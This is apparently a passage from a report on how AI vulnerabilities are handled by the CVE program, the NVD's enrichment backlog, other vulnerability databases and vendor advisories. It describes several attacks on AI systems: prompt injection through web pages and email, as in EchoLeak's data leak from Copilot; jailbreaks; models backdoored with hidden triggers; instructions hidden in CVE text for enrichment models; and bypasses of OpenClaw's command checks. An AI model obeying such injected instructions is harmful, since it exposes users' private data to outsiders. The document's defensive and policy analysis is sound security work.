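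The two-to-one ratio partly reflects the assignment rules, which make it easy for an ordinary bug to get an identifier but not for many attacks on models. Conventional flaws therefore may not be twice as common in practice.

### Prompt injection in applications

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions to forward the user's files. If the assistant follows them, it gives an outsider access to data, which fits the CVE definition. But models normally follow instructions in the text they receive.

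Keller reports in *No CVE, no problem?* that the AI working group was initially split over whether to classify prompt injection as a way of getting past a filter or as an injection flaw like those in older software. The choice matters because an injection flaw is a standard candidate for an identifier, while under the rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method should not count as a vulnerability. Exceptions include methods that are fundamentally ineffective or have a specific implementation flaw.

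The better way to decide whether a prompt injection flaw merits a CVE identifier is to look at what the application allows the model to do. If injected text only makes a chatbot write something silly, no security boundary has failed. If it makes an agent send private email to a stranger, the developer could have prevented the harm by restricting the agent's permissions or requiring the user's approval, even if no filter catches every malicious instruction.

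Another rule supports separate identifiers for each application. If products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, and there is a secure way to use it, each known vulnerable product must get its own identifier. If there is no secure way, they must share one. When CNAs aren't sure, they should assign separate identifiers. A single identifier for "prompt injection in language models" would be nearly useless to a security team because it would match almost every AI application the organisation runs.

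Many vendors don't formally acknowledge the AI flaws reported to them. For *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) disclosed prompt-injection flaws in email agents to 67 vendors. Only 22 formally acknowledged the risk, including the makers of all four major frameworks in the study, and the disclosures led to 16 CVE identifiers. Even if each identifier belonged to a different vendor, over three quarters of the vendors would have none. Some vendors may have been slow to respond and others may have disagreed with the report, and more identifiers could follow. Still, anyone counting these flaws from the CVE list would find at most 16.

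### Flaws in hosted services: EchoLeak

In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can answer questions using a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Security had found the flaw and named it EchoLeak. Instructions in an incoming email could cause Copilot to leak internal data to the sender without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

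EchoLeak fits the definition of a vulnerability because an outsider could obtain confidential data. It also shows that prompt injection can qualify for an identifier when the vendor agrees. Microsoft had already announced in June 2024 that it would publish CVE records for critical flaws in its cloud services, even when customers didn't need to act. Under the current rules, a record must carry an "exclusively-hosted-service" tag when every product it lists exists only as a hosted service. Security teams can use the tag to separate these records from those that require a patch.

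OpenAI (2025) generally assigns identifiers only for software it distributes, not for "server-side issues", so a similar flaw in ChatGPT would probably get no identifier from OpenAI. The CVE rules recommend, but don't require, that CNAs disclose a flaw and assign an identifier if it could cause significant harm or if others need to assess their own risk. Refusing identifiers for all server-side flaws would conflict with the rule against deciding by type of technology alone, but OpenAI's use of "generally" leaves room for exceptions.

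A researcher can still publish the flaw and ask for an identifier elsewhere. A CNA that has announced in advance that it won't assign one gives up its right to decide first, and a Root must then decide. But MITRE says it treats a case the vendor's CNA has declined as an ordinary request and ranks it among all other pending requests. With record numbers of reports arriving in 2026, the 72-hour limit may be hard to meet.

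When a vendor fixes a serious flaw itself, customers don't need to install a patch, but they may need to check whether anyone took their data before the fix. Without a public notice, they have no reason to check.

### Jailbreaks and other weaknesses of the model

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it produces something its maker trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and "policy bypasses" from its CVE policy and asks people to report them through other channels. Anthropic also handles jailbreaks separately: its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, and directs security researchers to a different procedure for vulnerabilities.

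The definition doesn't clearly rule out jailbreaks. A model's refusal to help build a weapon could be an "explicit or implicit security policy", which a jailbreak would violate. The rule on imperfect detection is a stronger reason to exclude them. Developers know that training and filters won't stop every harmful request, so one prompt that succeeds doesn't reveal a discrete error. A coding mistake that let any user switch off the filter would be different, because it would be a flaw in the implementation.

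Jailbreaks can differ greatly in severity. In 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a framework for rating them. It developed the draft with its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to its models to secure their software. A framework like this could give jailbreaks a rating similar to a CVSS score without adding them to the CVE list.

### Malicious packages, model files and skills

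General-purpose malicious code does not receive a CVE identifier, however dangerous it is. The rules forbid CNAs from treating it as a vulnerability because it does what its author intended. But if an attacker alters a legitimate product to make it malicious, a CNA may treat the altered product as a vulnerability. For example, the backdoor that an attacker planted in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, received the identifier CVE-2024-3094.

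The same distinction applies to AI. A fake package named to resemble a popular machine-learning library would not receive a CVE identifier, but a release of the real library that an attacker had tampered with could. Agent skills are bundles of instructions and code that add abilities to an agent. A skill written to steal passwords would not receive an identifier, but a trusted skill that someone hijacked through an update might.

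Model files are more complicated because some formats can carry code that runs when a program loads them. A file like this that an attacker uploads is malware. But if a framework's developers say it loads untrusted files safely and it runs the code anyway, the framework has a vulnerability, and a CVE identifier helps everyone who uses it. An organisation that relies on CVE records alone will miss the malicious file, so it needs separate controls on where its packages, models and skills come from.

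### When the vendor disagrees: Ray

Anyone may dispute a CNA's decision or the content of a record. The parties should first try to settle the matter themselves. If they can't, the formal process can end with the CNA rejecting the record, or with the record staying on the list with a "disputed" tag and an explanation. One record for Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI workloads across many machines, was rejected, and another stayed on the list as disputed.

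Ray's job interface lets people send it code to run. In the versions researchers examined in 2023, it didn't check who sent the code, so anyone who could reach it over a network could take over the system. MITRE published a record on 28 November 2023. In that record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), Ray's maker, Anyscale, objects that the report is "irrelevant" because, according to its documentation, Ray is meant to run only in a strictly controlled network. CISA later added a severity score of 9.8.

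Two days after publication, Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) announced that the company had fixed four of five flaws reported around the same time. Anyscale called those four flaws bugs rather than vulnerabilities. It did not consider the missing check even a bug, describing it as "a long-standing design decision", according to TechTarget. The security company Oligo later reported that attackers were exploiting Ray servers exposed to the internet.

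Anyscale eventually added token authentication, which requires users to present a secret code, but left it off by default in version 2.52.0. VulnCheck assigned a new identifier for that default on 26 November 2025, but had withdrawn it by 2 December at the request of MITRE, acting as the Root. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) explains that the report "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model" and adds that the new record conflicted with the 2023 one.

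These results are hard to reconcile, because the vendor's security model was enough to remove the second record, while the first remains on the list with the vendor's objection attached. Avoiding a duplicate was a good reason to withdraw the second record, but that didn't require finding the flaw invalid.

The August 2026 guidance does not apply to older records, and it would not settle the argument if it did. Ray's default let attackers in directly, which favours assigning an identifier. Anyscale had documented the risk, which allows a CNA to refuse an identifier, although the number of organisations that left Ray exposed would affect whether the risk was "widely known". Anyscale also planned to turn authentication on by default. If it did so to address a vulnerability, other CNAs should accept that the vulnerability existed.

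The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* now lets some AI companies assign identifiers for flaws they find in other suppliers' products, but under a stricter test. They may not assign one if the flaw is exposed only in an installation that the supplier doesn't support. A participant who discovered the Ray flaw today might not be allowed to give it an identifier, even though attackers have exploited it.

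For defenders, the disputed record is more useful than a rejected one. The NVD leaves rejected records out of search results by default, but its *CVE-2023-48022* page remains visible and carries a "Disputed" label. But CISA listed only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected, so a scanner that relies on that list could miss a newer installation with authentication switched off.

In October 2025, some CVE Board members suggested that a group with several perspectives make final rulings on disputes. Others preferred to keep both positions on the record and let users judge. The Ray case supports the second view, because whether the flaw matters depends on how an organisation has set up its network.

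### What vendors' reporting policies cover

A flaw can reach a CNA only if someone reports or publishes it, and many AI companies make reporting difficult. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, chosen from product lists by the research company Gartner. Of these vendors, 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but only 18% (48 vendors) explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

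The researchers divided the vendors into three groups:

- Proactive vendors (46, or 17%) explain which AI flaws they accept. Many of them build models.
- Silent vendors (115, or 44%) accept vulnerability reports but don't mention AI flaws. Many make generative AI applications.
- Restrictive vendors (103, or 39%) reject AI reports or have no reporting channel. Many sell data science tools.

The "restrictive" label is misleading for most vendors in that group, because they had no channel for reporting flaws. Of the 264 vendors, 96 had no channel, which leaves only about seven in the group that could have had one and turned AI reports away.

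Policies that do discuss AI treat its flaws very differently:

| Type of flaw | In scope |
|---|---|
| Flaws defined by a security goal, such as protecting data | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 90% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors) | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 27% |
| Hallucination | 17% |

These percentages come from a few dozen vendors at most. They also describe what a company will accept as a report, which is an easier standard to meet than the one for a CVE identifier. A vendor may pay a researcher for reporting a prompt injection, fix it on its servers and never publish a CVE record.

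Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 reported AI incidents linked to the vendors. Most of the incidents involved harmful content, while vendors and academic researchers focused on technical flaws. Most security teams would therefore not look in the CVE list for much of the harm that people report from AI.

### Should the CVE list cover model behaviour?

The most detailed case against assigning CVEs to models comes from NVIDIA, which makes both AI frameworks and models. *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* compares a model to a database. When an attacker steals data by entering database commands in a badly written web form, the fault lies in the application that passed the commands on, because the database worked as designed. By the same reasoning, an application that gives strangers unlimited access to a model is responsible for what they extract from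 it.

To decide whether a model deserves an identifier, NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help people find and fix it. For jailbreaks, leaks of training data and most other attacks, NVIDIA answers no to both, because every model is susceptible to them. It allows one possible exception, for a model that someone has deliberately trained to misbehave when it encounters a hidden trigger, because that model is a specific file that users can identify and delete.

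Keller, who supports wider coverage, argues that defenders use CVE identifiers to connect advisories, scanners and patches, and that without an equivalent for AI, companies report flaws inconsistently and fix them unevenly. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for new AI vulnerability standards within established systems such as the CVE Program. The problem they describe is real, although the companies behind both arguments sell security products and would benefit from having more flaws to track.

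An existing CVE weakens NVIDIA's claim that a system working as designed can't be vulnerable. The CVE rules cite CVE-2004-2761, which covers a cryptographic algorithm that became insecure as computers got faster. The algorithm worked as its designers intended, and the weakness affected every product that relied on it. The rules also allow CNAs to recognise new types of vulnerability as technology and attitudes change, and a weakness shared by all language models could qualify on the same grounds.

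NVIDIA's second question is harder to answer. Organisations could replace the weak algorithm with a stronger one, but they can't replace a language model with one that nobody can jailbreak. An identifier would be more useful for a weakness that affects particular versions of a model and that the maker has fixed in a later one. A company still running an affected version could then learn that it needs to upgrade, as it would with any other software.

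## Public databases and what they add to a CVE record

Security teams rarely work from the original CVE record. Most scanners and other databases use the NVD's copy, according to *Never Emitted* (2026), a paper on the vulnerability records that GitHub publishes. NIST used to aim to add details to every record in the NVD, but since 15 April 2026 it has prioritized three groups of records, none of which is specifically for AI products.

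### How a record becomes a scanner alert

A new record usually reaches the NVD within an hour of its publication on the CVE List. It includes the CNA's description, references and list of affected products, and often a severity score and a weakness type. CISA may also add some of these details. Since November 2024 the NVD has named the organisation that supplied each addition, according to NIST's *National Vulnerability Database* page.

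Enrichment then has five steps, which NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* describes:

1. An analyst reads the references, labels them by type and searches the web for other public information.
2. The analyst picks a weakness type from a shortened version of the CWE list.
3. If the record has no severity score, the analyst works one out using CVSS 3.1.
4. The analyst writes an "applicability statement", which lists the affected products and versions as CPEs. It can include conditions, for example that a program is vulnerable only on a certain operating system.
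5. An experienced colleague checks the result before NIST publishes it.

The fourth step takes the most time, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). Some vendors submit their own CPEs, but even large ones struggle with NIST's format, and analysts then have to redo the work. Products that aren't yet in the CPE dictionary take even longer, which is a disadvantage for AI products because many of them are new.

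Scanners use CPEs to match installed software to known flaws. Suppose a developer's laptop has an OpenClaw release from April 2026. A scanner lists the laptop's programs by vendor, product and version, then compares them with the CPEs in its copy of the NVD. The record for the OpenClaw flaw CVE-2026-53806 gives the vendor and product as `openclaw:openclaw` and covers all versions before 2026.5.12, so the scanner raises an alert.

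Without the CPE, a person could still read in the description that OpenClaw is affected and which version fixes it, and could still see the severity score of 8.8. But a scanner that matches only on CPEs would have nothing to compare with the laptop's software. It would raise no alert, and its report would look the same as one for a laptop without the flaw. Sorting the results by severity wouldn't help, because the flaw wouldn't be among them.

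In this case VulnCheck put the CPE in the record. When a CNA leaves it out, the scanner misses the flaw until someone else adds the CPE, unless the scanner can also match on a package name such as a purl.

Poor enrichment can also cause false alarms. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026), a blog post from the vulnerability-disclosure project disclose.io, points out that auditors and customers often see a product only through scanner results. A flaw the vendor has already fixed can look unresolved to them.

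### What NIST changed in April 2026

NIST (2026) attributed the change to rising volume. It said submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't keep up with submissions.

The 263% figure is probably too high. The yearly totals that Girnus and colleagues compiled give an increase of 144%, which still means the volume more than doubled. NIST may have given the 2025 total as a percentage of the 2020 total, which would make the real increase 163%. NIST's count of submissions may also include some that never became published records.

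A lapsed contract contributed to the backlog, along with the volume of CVEs. NIST's contract for enrichment ended in February 2024, and the work almost stopped. Managers had known since July 2022 that the existing contractor couldn't take part in the renewal, but the replacement contract didn't come until May 2024, and its analysts weren't fully trained until November. The Office of Inspector General found that the backlog grew from about 13,000 records at the start of June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025, and that NIST had no strategic plan for the database. NIST called a draft of the evaluation incomplete and unfair, but accepted all six of its recommendations.

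NIST now gives priority to flaws in three groups:

- flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue, which NIST aims to enrich within one business day of their listing
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software", as a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity defines it

NIST's recent record falls short of the one-day target for the KEV catalogue. The Office of Inspector General checked 226 flaws that still needed analysis when they entered the catalogue between February 2024 and December 2025. NIST took longer than one weekday for 34% of them. The catalogue also doesn't help a team that wants to patch a flaw before attackers exploit it, because it lists only flaws that attackers have already exploited.

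Everything else stays in the NVD without a date for enrichment. NIST's announcement called these records "lowest priority", but the website labels them "Not Scheduled" and the interface that programs use, the API, still has the older word "Deferred". These are the labels that matter most to a team that uses the data, from NIST's *Vulnerability Status*:

| Website | API | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Awaiting Enrichment | Awaiting Analysis | NIST has selected the record but not started |
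| Enriched | Analyzed | NIST has finished |
| Modified After Enrichment | Modified | The record changed after NIST finished, so the details may be out of date |
| Not Scheduled | Deferred | NIST has no current plan to enrich the record |

Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a record. NIST reviews the requests "as resources allow" and promises no response time.

NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has already supplied one. It may still add one if the CNA's score clearly doesn't fit the evidence, or if a user asks. Ruben Bos argues against this change in *Two Months In* (2026), because CNAs vary in expertise and may be biased, while NIST was independent. Bos adds that FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, requires providers to use NIST's score.

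The Office of Inspector General supported the change with fairly strong evidence. Three of its specialists scored a sample of flaws, with two working separately on each. The two chose identical CVSS inputs for only 8 of 69 flaws, or 12%. A second score is therefore more another opinion than a correction. NIST replied, however, that its analysts have months of training and check each other's scores. The office also asked NIST for evidence that CNAs' scores were biased, and NIST supplied none.

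Few records lack a score, and missing product names are a bigger problem. In *Ties at the Top* (2026), a comparison of CVSS and EPSS, about 92% of the eligible records from the first quarter of 2026 had a usable CVSS score 30 days after publication, up from 82% for 2025.

NIST also moved every unenriched record that entered the NVD before 1 March 2026 to "Not Scheduled". None of these records was in the KEV catalogue. NIST says it will consider them under the new criteria when it has time, although some headlines reported that it had dropped them for good. They probably include many AI flaws, because Girnus and colleagues counted more than 3,700 AI records in 2024 and 2025, when the backlog built up.

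In *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger’s Enriched Vulnerability*, Jericho (2026) recorded 123,755 "Not Scheduled" records on 15 April and only 46,788 on 7 May, and asked where the other 76,967 had gone. NIST had probably relabelled them. According to its announcement, it had marked many older records as deferred in 2025 and planned to move them in batches to "Modified After Enrichment". The number fell in steps of just under 20,000, which is consistent with that plan. If so, NIST had already enriched those records once and only gave them a more accurate label during those three weeks.

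### How many records NIST still enriches

Bos counted what happened to the CVE records published in the first two months of the new policy, from 15 April to 15 June 2026:

| Outcome by mid-June | Records | Share of all published |
|---|---|---|
| Published and not rejected | 13,441 | 100% |
| Selected by NIST for enrichment | 8,342 | 62% |
| Analysed by NIST | 6,759 | 50% |
| Given CPEs by NIST | 6,755 | 50% |
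| Given a severity score by NIST | 2,645 | 20% |
| Not scheduled | 5,099 | 38% |

His company sells enrichment data to NVD users, so it benefits from showing gaps in the NVD, but anyone can check his counts against the public status labels. Vulners (2026), another enrichment vendor, reported that a quarter of recent records were labeled "Not Scheduled" four days after the change.

Half of all records had no CPE from NIST at the time of the count, but some of those were only delayed. The median time from publication to analysis fell from more than ten days for January's records to under four for May's and two for June's. As Bos notes, these medians leave out records still in the queue, so the real delays were longer.

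*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, reports that on 10 September only 71% of the Glasswing records published since the programme's expansion in June had CPE data in the NVD. By 28 October, 93% did. The companies in the study include Microsoft, Apple and Google, whose operating systems and browsers are clearly among NIST's priorities. Small open-source projects probably wait longer for CPE data, if NIST selects them at all.

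The share may also have fallen since June. Through the end of 2025, NIST had never processed more than 5,000 records in a month, which is less than a third of the almost 17,000 that CNAs published in October 2026. NIST may work faster now that it skips most severity scores, since scoring and adding CPEs together took about 80% of analysts' time on each record. Bos's count predates the autumn surge, so it doesn't show how the NVD handled it.

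### Are most AI libraries now unenriched?

The new priorities make it tempting to conclude that NIST now ignores most AI libraries. The definition of critical software gives some support to that view. Software qualifies if it has, or directly depends on, a component with at least one of these attributes:

- It runs with elevated privileges or manages privileges.
- It has direct or privileged access to networks or computing resources.
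- It controls access to data or to operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment.
- It performs a function critical to trust, or works outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access.

A GPU driver fits easily because it runs with high privileges and controls hardware. A model server such as vLLM, which accepts requests over a network and uses GPUs, could qualify under a broad reading of the second attribute. So could an agent that runs commands on its user's computer. But that reading would also cover most server software, and NIST would again be enriching nearly every CVE.

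The categories that go with the definition are narrower. Those listed in Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* include operating systems, web browsers, identity systems, network protection and backup software. None mentions AI. A library counts only "in specific cases", when software in one of the other categories contains it and can't work without it. A framework for training models would seldom qualify.

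An AI library could still qualify because a federal agency uses it. NIST has not released an exact list of the products it covers, as Jericho complained in May, so outsiders can't tell in advance which libraries qualify.

Individual records show that NIST does not exclude AI products. It marked the June record for OpenClaw as analysed, although the agent belongs to none of the named categories. In late November, CISA added a flaw in MONAI Label, an AI-assisted tool for labelling medical images, to the KEV catalogue, according to NewsBreak's *CISA adds two known exploited vulnerabilities to catalog*. That puts the flaw, CVE-2026-133968, in NIST's first priority group. Two records aren't enough to show how NIST handles most AI libraries, though, and the MONAI Label flaw got priority because attackers had already exploited it.

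If AI libraries matched Bos's figures for all software, about half of their new records lacked a CPE from NIST in mid-June. The share was probably higher, because AI libraries are outside the named categories and many are missing from the CPE dictionary. The claim is therefore plausible for libraries, but nobody has confirmed it with a count. It is probably wrong for GPU drivers, which fit the definition of critical software.

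An organisation can find the answer for its own software by searching the NVD's API for the name of each AI package it uses and counting the records that have the status "Deferred" or no CPE. The search has to look for the name in the description, because a search by CPE would miss the records that lack one.

### Other sources of enrichment

Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 says in IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) that it "stopped being safe a while ago" to treat a CVE record and its enrichment as a single reliable source, as many businesses do. Several free databases can fill some of the gaps in this data, but they cover different products and add different details.

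| Source | Coverage | Speed | Format | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVD | All published CVE records, with enrichment for some | Copies within about an hour; enrichment takes days to months | NVD API, with CPEs | No product names from NIST on many records |
| Vulnrichment (CISA) | CVE records since 2024 | One day for the OpenClaw record | Part of the CVE record itself | No CPEs since December 2024 |
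| GitHub Advisory Database | Open-source packages | Depends on GitHub's review | GitHub's API and OSV files | No closed products such as GPU drivers |
| OSV | Open-source software | Depends on the databases it collects from | OSV files and an API | Little on commercial or hosted products |
| EUVD (European Union) | CVE records and other European and vendor sources | Depends on its sources | Website and API | Takes most details from other publishers |
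| GCVE | More than 25 public sources | Depends on its sources | Website, API and bulk downloads | Repeats gaps and errors in its sources |

CISA started Vulnrichment in May 2024, when NIST's work had nearly stopped. CISA's analysts add severity scores where the CNA left them out, as well as weakness types and references. They also assess exploitation, automation and impact, as they did for the OpenClaw flaw. NIST and CISA used the same contractor without coordinating, and the Office of Inspector General found at least 21,000 cases in which both had done the same task for the same flaw.

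Vulnrichment can't replace the NVD for scanners, however. CISA stopped writing CPEs in December 2024, partly because they took so long, which left NIST as the only government source of them. In a survey by the Office of Inspector General, 75% of respondents relied less on the NVD than before the backlog, but 80% still thought it provided unique data. The respondents had all signed an open letter criticising NIST, so the first figure may overstate how many users rely less on the NVD, while the second is more convincing because it comes from critics.

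For open-source AI software, such as PyTorch, vLLM or an MCP server, GitHub's database and OSV are usually the better choice. OSV, short for Open Source Vulnerabilities, is both a data format and a database that Google runs. An OSV entry lists the affected versions of a package under the name developers use to install it, so a scanner can compare the entry with a project's list of dependencies without waiting for NIST to write a CPE.

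GitHub publishes its advisories through an API and as OSV files, which most other databases copy. *Never Emitted* found that only the API version includes credits for the people who reported a flaw. Scanners don't need those credits, but anyone counting how many flaws AI tools have found does. GitHub also has its own queue of advisories waiting for review, so a missing entry doesn't prove that a package is safe.

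ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the European Vulnerability Database (EUVD). GCVE is a decentralised system in which many organisations can issue identifiers and publish records without a central authority. *GCVE* (2026), a paper on the system, reports that its public database opened in January 2026. GCVE also combines lists of exploited flaws from CISA and ENISA and labels each entry with its source. Both databases make an organisation less dependent on US agencies and put more information in one place. They help less with missing product names, because when neither the CNA nor NIST has written one, there may be nothing to collect.

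The right combination of databases therefore depends on the layer of the AI stack. OSV covers most of what a developer installs from a package registry, but for drivers and other closed products, developers depend on the NVD and the vendors. None of these databases has much information that a scanner can use to assess a hosted model.

### Plans to rebuild the NVD

On 12 August 2026 NIST published a request for information on modernising the NVD "in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", with comments due by 13 October. It contains 30 questions, according to Poireault's *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (2026). Among other things, NIST asks whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough (ANSI, *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*, 2026). It also asks how the NVD should connect to vendor advisories and asset inventories,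 and which tasks AI could do without human review.

NIST had already begun to use AI for enrichment. *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes a tool called V-etalon, which NIST plans to release on GitHub. In September NIST held a webinar, announced in *ITL AI Webinar* (2026), on a system of AI agents for enriching records, with early results from its use at the NVD. NIST is also revising the CPE standard, in part to describe hardware better, and held a workshop on the revision in June. In its reply to the Office of Inspector General, NIST said it might let applicability statements use other kinds of product names. That would help with AI packages whose developers have never registered a CPE.

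Automation could clear the queue, but it could also make errors harder to notice. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* warns that a model might confidently produce wrong product names and version ranges, and that scanners would use them as if they were correct. A team can search for records with no CPE, but a record with a wrong version range looks complete. The post also points out that outsiders can influence the text of a CVE description, so an attacker could hide instructions in it for the model. It calls for NIST to publish error rates, label AI-generated details and set a time limit for corrections. These requests are reasonable, and labeling should be the easiest because the NVD already shows who supplied each detail.

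The Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute replied jointly with *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, in which Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek propose four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE ecosystem. There is a good argument for doing more than repairing one database. NIST has to write product names mainly because records arrive with them missing or badly formatted, and only the CVE Program can change what it requires of CNAs.

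NIST does not appear to have announced any decision based on the replies. The main change since the deadline has been to the CVE Program. On 3 December ENISA joined CISA and MITRE as its third "Top-Level Root", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Joins CISA and MITRE As Top-Level Root in the CVE Program*. Existing European CNAs can now choose to move under ENISA. The role doesn't involve enriching records, so ENISA can use it to reduce the number of missing product names only by persuading its CNAs to supply them.

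## Vendor advisories and flaws that have no CVE identifier yet

When the NVD doesn't name the product a flaw affects, the vendor's advisory often does, and the vendor knows which versions it changed. But AI vendors publish advisories in different places and formats, and some open-source projects don't request CVE identifiers. A team that runs several AI products therefore has to combine the sources itself.

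### What AI vendors publish

Microsoft discloses flaws in monthly batches through its Security Update Guide. Microsoft's *June 2026 Security Updates* (2026) lists 219 CVE identifiers, each with the product, a CVSS score and an assessment of how likely exploitation is. It also shows whether Microsoft has written an FAQ, a workaround or a mitigation. The guide's data files (Microsoft, 2026) add the CPE, the weakness type, the CNA that issued the identifier and whether the customer needs to act.

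The March batch included a flaw in Azure MCP Server, which connects agents to Microsoft's cloud. BeyondMachines' *Microsoft March 2026 Patch Fixes 79 Vulnerabilities, Eight Critical* (2026) lists it as CVE-2026-26118, an "elevation of privilege" rated "Important". A customer learns from that entry that an attacker could gain unauthorized rights, but not which of the server's tools contains the error.

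NVIDIA issues a numbered bulletin for each product, with a table of the flaws and instructions for getting the fix. Bulletin 5914, from November 2026, is one of the latest that stack.watch lists and covers Model Optimizer, which makes trained models smaller and faster. For some of NVIDIA's open-source libraries, though, the fix has no version number. Vulners reproduces a June 2026 bulletin that lists the fix for NVTabular, a data-preparation library, as a particular commit (one saved change in the project's code). A May bulletin for Merlin, a framework for recommendation systems, lists the fix as any commit after 11 March 2026. A scanner that compares version numbers can't tell whether a copy of the code has either fix, so someone has to find out when the organisation copied it.

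Summaries by government agencies can be even less specific. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) gives an exact version for DGX Spark, a small AI computer, but only "multiple versions" for the agent software NemoClaw and OpenShell. It can alert readers to NVIDIA's bulletins but can't replace them.

Advisories for many coding agents and open-source model servers, including Claude Code and vLLM, appear on the projects' GitHub pages. A typical OpenClaw advisory from 2 April 2026, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, gives the affected versions (up to 2026.3.28), the first fixed version (2026.3.31), the commit that fixed the flaw and the name of the person who reported it. This is more detail about the fix than Microsoft usually provides, because the code is public. But the maintainers fill in the details themselves, and they decide whether to request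 a CVE identifier.

Notices about hosted models give customers the least information. Microsoft's notice *CVE-2026-26133 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* describes the flaw in one sentence: an outsider could use command injection to make the assistant disclose information over a network. It doesn't include dates for customers to check in their logs or the kind of data at risk. Microsoft's notices of 5 March 2026 about critical flaws in other cloud services include the line "Customer action required: No", according to a repost by TripleHelix (2026), a moderator on a security forum. Given OpenAI's policy on server-side flaws, ChatGPT users may not get even this much information through the CVE list.

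### Advisories that machines can read

The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a standard file format that lets software read advisories, which helps when a security team receives hundreds a week, too many to read itself. A CSAF file has three main parts: a description of the document, a list of products, and a list of vulnerabilities with the status of each product. In *CVE-2026-55006*, a CSAF file from the Dutch cybersecurity agency NCSC-NL, the first part contains the format's version, the language, a legal notice and a label that allows anyone to share the file.

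Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) lets a vendor state whether a flaw affects its product. The status can be "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". Vendors can publish VEX statements in CSAF files or other formats. The statements are most useful when a product contains a flawed component but never runs the flawed part. AI applications often include dozens of open-source packages, so a scanner can raise many alerts about flawed code that the application never runs.

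CVE-2026-26323, a flaw in OpenClaw, shows how a missing VEX statement can lead to false alerts. The flaw has a severity score of 8.6 and covers versions 2026.1.8 to 2026.2.13. According to its description, the error is in a script for the project's contributors, and the package ordinary users install doesn't include that script. A scanner that matches only on versions would raise a severe alert for every laptop with one of those versions. A VEX statement marking the installed package as "not affected" would let the scanner drop the alert automatically.

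Microsoft has made the clearest commitment to these formats of any AI vendor. It has provided a CSAF file for each of its CVEs since 2024, which should include those for Copilot and Azure MCP Server (Microsoft, 2025). In October 2025 it began adding VEX statements, starting with Azure Linux, its own version of Linux. Customers therefore can't assume that Microsoft's AI products have VEX statements, and they need to ask other AI suppliers about each format separately.

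Government agencies sometimes produce CSAF files for projects that publish only on GitHub. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) did this for OpenClaw's February advisories, and CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's incident-response centre, republished the file. The BSI issued another at the end of March. According to the revision history in CIRCL's copy (2026), the BSI added CVE numbers one day after publication and again three weeks after. Organisations that waited for those numbers would have started responding late, even though the advisory was already available.

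### More than 600 advisories for one agent

OpenClaw had more advisories than most teams could follow. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. It became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw two days later, according to Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*. By 3 March it had more stars than any other software project on GitHub.

Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, counted 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April and divided them into three waves:

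| Wave | Dates in 2026 | Advisories | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4.3 |
| Second | 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12.5 |
| Third | 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 5.4 |
| All | 75 days | 470 | 6.3 |

The first wave came from a coordinated audit. The second began while developers were still merging fixes from the first and tripled the total in twelve days. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the third to a broader group of researchers and a more mature disclosure process. The waves, like the jump from the TensorFlow audits in 2021, are poor evidence that the software got worse.

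Most of these flaws were ordinary software errors. About half were in the gateway that connects OpenClaw's parts or in the code that accepts messages from services such as Slack and Telegram. Only 11 of the 470 advisories concerned the text that the language model reads, where prompt injection happens. Many advisories had a common cause. OpenClaw tried to judge a command's safety by its wording, and researchers kept finding ways around that check. Each workaround could produce its own advisory, so the advisories represent fewer than 470 unrelated mistakes.

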